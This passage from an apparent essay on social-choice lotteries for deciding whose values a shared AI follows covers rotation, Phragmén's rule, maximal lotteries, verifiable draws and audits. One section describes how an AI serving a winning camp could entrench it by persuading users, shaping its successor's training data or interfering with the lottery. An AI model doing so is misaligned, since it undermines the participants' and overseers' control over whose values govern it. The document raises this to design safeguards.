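The designer can guarantee this split and still give all 100 participants equal chances. She lists them camp by camp, picks one of the first ten names at random, and takes every tenth name from there. This always selects six people from the a camp, three from the b camp and one from the c camp. She then assigns them to terms in random order. Each participant has a 1/100 chance of governing any given term, whatever anybody reports. So nobody can gain by lying if welfare adds up across terms.

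If a camp is entitled to 3.4 terms, this method gives it either three or four, and 3.4 on average. Lackner and Maly (2021) call these limits lower and upper quota in *Perpetual Voting* and use them to compare rules for repeated decisions. Rounding every camp's entitlement to a fixed number of terms would be simpler, but one person's report could then move a whole term from one camp to another. That would give people near the rounding threshold a reason to lie.

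A rotation doesn't require the designer to identify camps. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, analyse a rule that lets each voter on a fixed list decide one round in turn, then starts the list again. Like random dictatorship, the rule is strategyproof because a voter's report matters only when she is the one deciding. Chatterji, Roy and Sen (2012), in *The structure of strategy-proof random social choice functions over product domains*, extended Gibbard's result on random dictatorship to decisions about several issues. They found that the strategyproof rules draw a sequence of voters, one for each issue. The sequence can name the same voter every time, as in a single draw, or follow a rotation. Their result assumes that a voter's preferences on one issue don't depend on the others, and that she never accepts a loss on a more important issue in return for gains on less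 important ones.

Rotation needs many turns to work well. With 100 participants in random order and only ten turns, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody from the c camp gets one. After 100 turns, the camp has had exactly ten. Borodin and Lueger prove that after q complete rounds of the list, every group has received at least q/(q + 1) of what a standard test of proportionality would guarantee it. Rotation is therefore better suited to tasks than to yearly terms.

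Rotating through the participants also guarantees that each gets a turn within 1,000 tasks, including the one in 1,000 who would publish the hospital's records, whereas independent draws would have a 63 percent chance of picking her at least once in that many tasks. If users know the order, they can wait for a turn that suits them.

### Rules that take past results into account

Quotas and rotations stay the same when people's wishes overlap or change. In 2020, Martin Lackner proposed perpetual voting, in which each decision depends partly on who lost earlier ones. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who choose an outing every week without knowing what they will want in later weeks. One measure of fairness in this field is the length of a person's "dry spells", or runs of decisions that go against her.

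Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study a rule adapted from a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. It treats every decision as a load that its supporters share:

1. Everyone starts with a load of 0. In each term, participants name all the options they approve of.
2. For each option, the organiser adds one unit of load to its supporters, filling up the lowest loads first, as water fills the lowest parts of a container. Supporters whose load is already above the resulting level take none of it.
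3. The option with the lowest level wins. The supporters who shared its unit now carry that level of load, and everybody else's load stays the same.
4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new loads in the next term.

Suppose each of the 100 participants approves only her own camp's response. If camp a wins the first term, its 60 members each carry 1/60 of a unit. The table shows the level for each option in sixtieths of a unit, and ties go to the smaller camp.

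| Term | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | b |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | a |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | a |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | b |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | a |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | a |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | c |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 | b |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 | a |

The camps get six, three and one terms without anyone setting a quota. Chandak and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. If 20 percent of voters agree with each other in half the rounds, at least 10 percent of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number, will have the approval of someone in that group. The guarantee holds after every round.

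But the c camp has to wait until the eighth term. If the developer retires the AI after seven terms, the camp will have had none, whereas independent draws would have given it a 52 percent chance of at least one. A small camp that expects the AI to be retired early may prefer the lottery.

Proportionality also reduces welfare, and *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) measures the loss by comparing welfare with and without the requirement. In the example, always choosing *a* would collect 600 approvals over ten terms, while Phragmén's rule collects 460. In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, the loss was larger for rotation, which satisfied voters less on average than any other rule they tested. A voter whose turn it is may pick something that only she approves of, even when she would have been equally happy with something more popular.

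Chandak and colleagues also tried these rules on moral disagreements. They used the Moral Machine data to train a separate model for each of 197 countries, then had the models vote in 100 rounds on dilemmas chosen to produce disagreement. A single model trained on data from all the countries chose the option with the most votes in 84 percent of rounds. Phragmén's rule and four others designed to be proportional left the least satisfied quarter of the country models better off and distributed satisfaction more equally. The experiment measured how well decisions matched the models' predicted preferences, so it doesn't show whether people in those countries would have found the results fairer.

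*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) considers voters who rank the options instead of approving them. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes between combining preferences anew for each decision and combining them once into a scoring rule that makes every decision. A designer worried about coherence might prefer the second approach, because all the decisions would at least come from one rule.

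### Why taking past results into account rewards lying

Once past results affect later decisions, a participant can gain by pretending to have lost. Borodin and Lueger give an example with three voters and two rounds. All three want the same option in the first round, and each wants a different one in the second. If everyone is honest under Phragmén's rule, each carries a load of 1/3 after the first round, and a tie-break decides the second. A voter who would lose the tie-break can claim to want something else in the first round. The option they all want still wins, but the other two voters now carry a load of 1/2 each and she carries none, so she wins the second round as well. This is called free-riding, and if all three try it, none of them votes for the option they all want.

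Free-riding can also undermine a compromise. Suppose each participant approves of her own camp's response and of response d, which she values at 0.8. Phragmén's rule then chooses d in all ten terms. But if members of the a camp stop approving d, the rule chooses a in six terms and d in four. The a camp's average value per term rises from 0.8 to 0.92, while everybody else's falls from 0.8 to 0.32.

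According to Chandak and colleagues, earlier impossibility theorems imply that no proportional rule in this setting can be strategyproof. Borodin and Lueger regard the question as still open, though they know of no rule that is both proportional and strategyproof. They prove the weaker guarantee that, under Phragmén's rule, nobody can get a better result in the current round by lying about what she approves of in that round. This is enough for people who care only about the current round or can't predict later ones. But people who share an AI and fall into stable camps can predict quite well which responses will be popular.

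### When a camp uses its term to stay in power

With terms, the camp that wins a draw has time to protect its values from the next draw. Without breaking any rule, an AI that follows those values might persuade users to adopt them before the designer collects new reports, write training data for its successor, or sign contracts that outlast the term.

Suppose the c camp would make its control permanent if it ever won a term, while the other camps would hand over power. After ten draws, there is a 65 percent chance that the c camp is in control, and its expected share of the ten terms is 41 percent rather than 10 percent. Repeated draws therefore favour whichever camp is most willing to entrench itself. If all three camps would make their control permanent, the first draw decides all ten terms, as in a one-shot lottery.

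Shorter terms give each winner less time to entrench itself, but they give more camps a chance to try. The designer can also prevent the AI from interfering with the lottery, the participants' reports and the training of successor models, whoever wins. She can draw the winners of all ten terms at the start, so that persuading users during one term can't change who governs the next. But newcomers then have to wait ten years for a chance. In the last months of a term, the AI could follow a rule against major new commitments, like the caretaker conventions for outgoing governments in some parliaments.

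It is harder to say when persuasion becomes entrenchment. After a year of the b camp's responses, users may come to like them, and Saunders counts winning converts as one benefit of drawing again. But an AI that talks to everybody every day has far more opportunity to persuade than an ordinary political party.

### When users with different draws meet in a dispute

A draw per user fails when one AI has to act for two people. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about a deposit, and both ask the AI to settle it. The landlord's user account follows a participant in the a camp, who thinks people should keep to a contract as written, while the tenant's follows someone in the b camp, who thinks hardship should count. Two accounts with independent draws will follow different camps more than half the time.

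If the AI only advises each side, the conflict is tolerable, since opposing lawyers also give opposing advice. But if the AI decides the dispute, it can pay the deposit to only one side. Using the values of whichever account opens the case would reward the person who files first. If the AI always used the landlord's values, one draw could decide his disputes with 50 tenants.

A separate draw for the dispute avoids both problems, as long as the system draws before either side can see the result and withdraw. A single draw for all deposit disputes would also treat every landlord and tenant alike.

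### Questions to settle in order

1. *Are the actions linked?* If they are, the draw interval should cover at least the whole set of linked actions, such as a trip, a coding project or a dispute. For unrelated queries, coherence doesn't set a minimum.
2. *Can people reverse them?* If not, the designer should forbid the act or require a person's approval before deciding how often to draw. She should treat anything that would entrench a camp in the same way.
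3. *Do people value shares?* If participants mainly want their views to appear some of the time, the designer should use many short intervals, or quotas if there can be only a few. Long intervals serve them better if they want a standard that the AI always follows.
4. *Must like cases match?* If a public body uses the AI to make decisions about people, the designer should draw by subject or by term, so that two patients who ask the same thing in the same year get the same treatment. If the AI only gives advice and discloses the draw, she can draw for each task.

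## Carrying out the draw and checking that it was done

Participants have little reason to trust a lottery that the designer could secretly rig. An auditor can check a per-query draw by counting how many of its thousands of responses follow each camp. A single draw produces only one winner, and every participant had some chance of winning, so participants can't detect cheating from the result and have to check the procedure instead.

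### Steps for a single draw

1. *Fix the pool and the weights.* Before any reports arrive, the designer publishes a numbered list of participants, under pseudonyms if necessary, with each person's chance of winning.
2. *Publish the rule.* It includes the exact calculation that turns a random number into a place on the list, any forbidden acts, and the method for training the AI on the winner's report.
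3. *Commit to a public source of randomness.* After collecting and sealing the reports, the designer announces which source she will use and when. The time must be far enough ahead that nobody can know the number yet.
4. *Draw.* When the source publishes its number, anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. *Train to the drawn values.* The designer uses the report that the winner filed before the draw, unchanged.
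6. *Verify the result.* An outside auditor compares the AI's responses with the winner's answers to contested queries that the designer never used in training.

If 100 participants have equal chances, one way to pick the winner is to divide the random number by 100 and add one to the remainder. For example, 7,341 leaves a remainder of 41, so participant 42 wins. If the chances are unequal, each participant gets a block of remainders proportional in size to her weight.

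The designer can seal the reports by publishing a hash of each one, a short string that a standard program computes from the text. Changing even one word changes the hash, so nobody can alter the winning report after the draw without the change showing.

For the last step, every participant has to answer the auditor's questions before the draw, because nobody knows yet who will win. If the AI agrees with the winner on 95 of 100 questions, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about four points. The test doesn't prevent the designer from training several models from the same report and releasing the one she likes best. Publishing the training method in advance limits that choice.

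*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method of random selection whose fairness outsiders can check, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. According to *Verifiable Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2022), the IETF picks the ten voting members of its nominations committee at random each year from eligible volunteers. People have used similar or identical methods for other selections, according to a later draft, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (IETF, 2023). But the committee serves for only a year, so a rigged draw there would do much less damage than one that fixed an AI's values permanently.

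### Where the random number comes from

People who don't trust each other can use commit-and-reveal to produce a random number together. In the version described in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019), Alice and Bob each choose a random number and publish a commitment to it, such as its hash. Once both commitments are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit using XOR.

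Adding two-digit numbers and dropping any hundreds has the same effect. If Alice's number is 37 and Bob's is 85, the sum is 122 and the result is 22. As long as Bob chose at random, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely, whatever Alice chose. The commitments stop either of them from waiting to see the other's number before choosing. In practice the numbers must be very long, because anyone could hash all 100 two-digit numbers and see which one matched a commitment.

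The weakness is that whoever reveals last learns the result before anyone else. If Alice sees Bob's number and dislikes the outcome, she can refuse to reveal hers. Suppose she belongs to the c camp in the example with camps of 60, 30 and 10, and a refusal forces everyone to start again. By refusing once if her camp loses the first draw, she raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1, or 19 percent.

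One remedy is to make each contributor post a bond that she forfeits if she refuses to reveal. This works only if the bond is worth more to her than the outcome, and control of an AI might be worth more than any bond she could afford. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* also describes a design in which a refusal only delays the result by an hour. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses two layers of commitments to randomize the order in which contributors reveal. With ten contributors, Alice would come last a tenth of the time, which would cut her camp's chance from 19 percent to 10.9 percent. The attack still works whenever she comes last, and if several contributors conspired, one of them would come last more often.

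A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times, is simpler to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. The operator sees each number first and could tamper with it, so the newer NIST format lets several beacons combine their numbers by commit-and-reveal. Only concern for reputation discourages an operator from skipping an unwelcome number. That may be enough for everyday uses, because a beacon that skipped often would soon look unreliable, but an operator who wanted to influence one AI lottery would need to skip only once. A designer can reduce this risk by combining the beacon's number with the result of a later public event that the operator can't influence, such as a televised national lottery.

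### How a rigged draw would show

If the designer secretly favours the c camp, she can draw in private until it wins, then publish the last draw as if it were the only one. She has a 90 percent chance of succeeding within 22 draws.

If she has followed the steps above, only one result is consistent with what she published. To get another, she would have to announce a second draw, which everyone would see, or change the list, the time or the formula. Such a change would not match the public record, and anyone who repeated the calculation from that record would get a different winner from the one she announced.

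She could still cheat by making several commitments. If she published the hashes of ten lists in different orders, each under a different project name, the chance that at least one list made a member of the c camp the winner would be about 65 percent. She could then reveal only that list. Participants therefore need to agree on one place where the commitment must appear, and to check that it contains only one commitment. They should be just as suspicious if the designer cancels a draw after the number is published and starts again with a supposedly new project.

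### Building a per-query draw

The most direct way to build a per-query draw is to train a separate model for each participant and pick one at random whenever a query arrives. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that each participant could have a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. The system can then record which participant it drew. Training the adapters is manageable for 100 participants but expensive for 100,000, and many participants will have answered too few questions to train even a small adapter.

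Another way is to train one model to give each response as often as participants would choose it. The compiled model described earlier is similar, but it matches the lottery's total impact and may not match the proportions on individual queries. A single model takes little compute to run, but it makes no separate draw that could be recorded.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an intermediate approach. They train a small set of reward functions, each of which scores responses from one consistent point of view, and then fine-tune a separate model to each. In their "distributional pluralism" mode, the system picks one of these models for each request with probability equal to its weight. They recommend this mode especially for creative work, such as writing stories or generating images, where it keeps the responses from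 all being alike.

The goal is for the set of reward functions to be pairwise calibrated: if 70 percent of people prefer one response to another, reward functions with about 70 percent of the weight should score that response higher. For a query x and two responses y₁ and y₂, let p* be the fraction of people who prefer y₁, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over queries and pairs of responses is at most ε.

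The paper proves that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions, even for a single query with known preferences. Approximate calibration needs only on the order of 1/ε reward functions. If each function copies the preferences of one of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error on any pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 25 people and 5 with 100. This shows only that a good set exists, since the designer never sees anyone's complete preferences. In practice, reward functions are added one at a time, each trained on the error that remains. In the paper's experiments, sets built this way had a lower squared error than even the best possible single reward function.

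The method works without data on who made each comparison, so it can't guarantee a random dictatorship. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, two populations gave identical comparisons, although b was nobody's first choice in one and the first choice of half the people in the other. A set of reward functions built to match either population would be perfectly calibrated to both. But a system that sampled from the set built for the first population would never give b, while one that sampled from the set built for the second would give it half the time.

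A calibrated set may also include a reward function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and call it an outlier if it disagrees much more than the best available one. They prove that removing outliers has only a limited effect on calibration. This guarantee is useful when people mostly agree, but if even the best reward function disagrees with people 40 percent of the time, then under the theorem either nothing counts as an outlier or outliers can make up two thirds of the total weight.

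In any case, a designer who promised proportional shares should be wary of removing outliers. On contested queries, a reward function for the c camp differs from those of nine participants in ten, so removing outliers might exclude the people the lottery was supposed to include. A list of forbidden acts excludes dangerous responses without reducing a minority's weight on everything else.

### What ordinary preference training already does

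Standard preference training resembles a per-query draw under some conditions. In Proposition 4, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, the fitted model has the same expected impact as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each query and gives the response that person would choose.

The proof needs only one step. Let μ(z) be the fraction of labels on query z that favour the first response, and let p(z) and α(z) be the model's probability of giving that response and the difference in features, as before. At the best fit, small changes to the weights no longer improve the result, which requires that

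average over queries of (p(z) − μ(z)) · α(z) = 0.

So replacing p(z) with μ(z) in the formula for impact changes nothing, and μ(z) is the probability that a random labeler chooses the first response.

This holds only if users send the same mix of queries as the labelers saw, training reaches such a best fit, and the model gives responses with the probabilities that its fitted weights imply. As with the compiled model, only the total impact has to match, not the proportions on each query.

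Corollary 1 adds the condition that labelers always choose the response they prefer. Training is then equivalent to a weighted vote on each query and is strategyproof and unanimous. If each labeler's weight is also the same on every query, training is a random dictatorship with those weights. Sending medical queries mainly to doctors would violate the last condition, but training would still be strategyproof. If labelers don't always choose the response they prefer, someone who slightly prefers a response and chooses it 55 percent of the time could make it more common by always choosing it.

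This seems to contradict the earlier finding that RLHF can give a slight majority everything. The results differ because of what developers do after fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain in their social choice survey that the next stage of training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favors high scores. If 60 percent of labelers prefer response a to response b, the fitted scores differ by about 0.41. Starting from equal probabilities, the model then gives response a 60 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 5 and 98 percent with β = 10. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers discard the proportions before training by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice.

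Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that a language model may resemble a random dictatorship even before this training, because it learns to continue text as its many writers did. The "voters" are the people who wrote the training data. Their weights depend on how much they wrote, and no designer chose those weights or asked whether they were fair.

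### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a different randomized rule. For two responses i and j, the margin M(i, j) is the number of participants who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery that gives response i with probability p(i) is a maximal lottery if, for every response j,

Σ p(i) · M(i, j) ≥ 0, summed over all responses i.

No response beats the lottery on average in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other response, the lottery always selects it. For the camps of 60, 30 and 10, the AI would always give response a, so this rule does not suit a designer who wants proportional shares.

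The rule randomizes when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40 participants rank three responses x, y, z, another 35 rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 25 rank them z, x, y. Then x beats y by 65 to 35, y beats z by 75 to 25, and z beats x by 60 to 40. The margins are 30, 50 and 20. To find the lottery, we make it tie with each response:

- against x: 20 · p(z) = 30 · p(y)
- against y: 30 · p(x) = 50 · p(z)
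- against z: 50 · p(y) = 20 · p(x)

The solution is p(x) = 0.5, p(y) = 0.2 and p(z) = 0.3. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof in general, as Gibbard's results imply. In this cycle, for example, if ten of the 40 participants who rank x first falsely rank y above x, the margin of x over y falls from 30 to 10, which lowers the probability of z, their last choice.

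| Rule and reports | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, honest reports | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery, honest reports | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Maximal lottery, ten participants lie | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The lie makes both their first and second choices more likely, so it benefits them however strongly they feel about each response. One participant could gain slightly by telling it alone. But if 16 tell it, y beats both other responses and wins every time.

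Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the rule with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that they trained to name a favourite colour. In each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population, then trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with a method designed to produce a maximal lottery.

In the first population, two in every five people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. Red has the highest Borda score, by 7 points to 6, although most people put blue first. The RLHF model nearly always output red, and the lottery model nearly always output blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, although nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed. In the last experiment, three equal groups formed a cycle. The lottery model output each colour about a third of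 the time, while the RLHF model always output green, which had no more support than the others. These experiments show that training can produce the intended lottery when there are three one-word responses and the developer knows everyone's preferences. Open-ended responses and real people would be a much harder test.

Maximal lotteries can also change abruptly after a small change in the population. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three AI models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. All the margins are the same size within both groups. If 49 percent of people are English speakers, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 about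 1 percent. If 51 percent are, the lottery always picks model 1. A random dictatorship is much steadier, because replacing 2 percent of the participants can't change any response's probability by more than two percentage points.

The researchers found a similar problem in data from LMArena, a website where people compare responses from different models. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the worst result over a range of plausible population mixes. It divided the weight among four models, which improved results for the worst-served language groups and made them modestly worse for the best-served. The study was about choosing between models, but the same instability could affect an AI's responses if the participants changed slightly from one year to the next.

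### How closely models match a target distribution

A designer who relies on one model to produce the right proportions needs evidence that it does. Researchers call the goal of producing those proportions distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines it as reproducing how often people in a specified population give each response.

A good overall match can hide large errors. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80 percent and 20 percent of the time. A model that reverses these figures still chooses A half the time overall, as people do, but it misrepresents both groups. Similarly, an AI could give the c camp 20 percent of queries about manuscripts and none about medicine, and still reach 10 percent overall if the two subjects were equally common.

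*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) measures how well Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, reproduces survey answers. The main test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. Jo scored each of the model's answer distributions by its Wasserstein distance from the real one, which is based on how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to make the two match. A perfect match scores 0.

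| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, tested on new questions | 0.13 |

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. Choosing the best temperature for each question scored well but requires knowing the real answers in advance. Temperature also can't change which option the model gives the highest probability, so it can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order.

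Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and measured the gap by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Fine-tuning only reduced the average distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the model lost some of its ability to write creatively. Larger models may do better on both tests, but matching proportions on survey questions doesn't guarantee matching them in ordinary conversation.

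Language models are unreliable at making the random choice themselves. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that they can describe a probability correctly but are strongly biased when asked to flip a coin or roll a die. The paper reduces this bias by having the model accept or reject candidate samples from another source, and notes that letting the model run code also helps. For a shared AI, it is easier to have an ordinary random number generator pick the participant and then to tell the model whose values to follow.

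The way a system turns probabilities into text can also destroy the mixture. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. As *Heads or Tails* (2025) points out, a model that decodes this way can't imitate a coin, however good its probabilities are. Random sampling also fails if the probabilities are wrong, for example if the model assigns 0.9 to heads.

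Sampling at a low temperature is close to greedy decoding. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first token decides which camp's response the user gets, and the model has learned the right proportions.

| Temperature | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |
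| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A developer might lower the temperature to make the AI more reliable at arithmetic, without realising that this also lets one camp decide nearly every contested query. This doesn't happen if the system draws a participant first, because the temperature then affects only how the model expresses that person's values.

### How many responses an auditor needs

To estimate a share p to within a margin e at 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs about

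n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/e²

independent responses. For the c camp's 10 percent and a margin of one point, this is 3.84 · 0.09/0.0001, or about 3,500.

| Camp | Share | Within one point | Within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 9,220 | 2,300 |
| b | 30% | 8,070 | 2,020 |
| c | 10% | 3,460 | 860 |

Serious cheating takes far fewer responses to detect. If the designer has excluded the c camp completely, 29 responses are enough for reasonable suspicion, because if c really had a 10 percent share, 29 responses would include none from c less than 5 percent of the time. But checking each of 20 subjects to within one percentage point would take about 69,000 responses.

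The responses must come from separate draws. If the system draws once per user account, 3,500 responses from one account reveal the result of only one draw, so the auditor needs 3,500 accounts. The accounts should also look ordinary, because a dishonest designer could run a fair lottery for known auditors and a different one for everyone else.

The auditor also has to decide which camp each response follows, and mistakes here can distort the measured share more than random variation in the sample does. If the auditor's software misreads 2 percent of the c camp's responses as another camp's and 2 percent of the other responses as the c camp's, a true share of 10 percent will appear as 11.6 percent. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce this error.

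An auditor can avoid much of this work if the system makes an explicit draw and keeps a record. Before each month, the designer commits to a secret key by publishing its hash. A public beacon then publishes a number. For every query, the system hashes the key, the beacon's number and a query label, and uses the result to pick the participant. Because the beacon publishes its number after the designer commits to a key, she cannot try many keys and keep one that favours her camp. At the end of the month, the designer reveals the key, and the auditor can recompute any draw. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen draws and finds no errors, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong.

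This check works for separate models or a sampled set of reward functions, but not for one model trained to match the proportions, because no step in that system selects a participant. Even when the draws are correct, the auditor still has to test whether the AI followed the values of the people drawn.

### Asking the same question again

Users can defeat a fair per-query draw by repeating a question. Someone who wants the response that only the c camp favours has a 10 percent chance of getting it on the first try, but a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it at least once in ten tries. An official at the health service who thinks parents should always know about a 16-year-old's treatment could ask until response b appeared, and she would have a 97 percent chance of getting it within ten tries.

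An audit of the proportions would not catch her, because every response still comes from an honest draw and the record contains about 60 percent a, 30 percent b and 10 percent c. But if all the officials behave this way, b is the only response anyone acts on.

The designer can prevent this by giving each combination of user and question a fixed seed, a number that determines the result of the draw. The system computes the seed by hashing a secret key with the user's identity and the question. A user who repeats a question gets the same participant's values, while different users still get independent draws, so the c camp can still expect 10 percent of users to receive its response. The key has to stay secret while it is in use, because a user who knew it could work out in advance which questions would get the response she wants. If the designer changes the key every month to allow audits,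 a user who keeps asking gets a new draw each month. If the response she wants has a 10 percent chance in each draw, she has a 72 percent chance of receiving it at least once in a year. To avoid this, the system can store the first result for each user and question and reuse it after the key changes.

A fixed seed works only if the system recognises the same question in different words. Otherwise, a user can get ten tries by wording it ten ways. The designer must therefore group questions by meaning, and mistakes will either let some users try again or give unrelated questions the same result. Users can also get more tries by opening several accounts or asking friends to try. When the AI decides cases, the seed should depend on the case instead of the user. If the health service computes it from the patient's case number, every official who asks what to do about the girl's request will get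 the same response.
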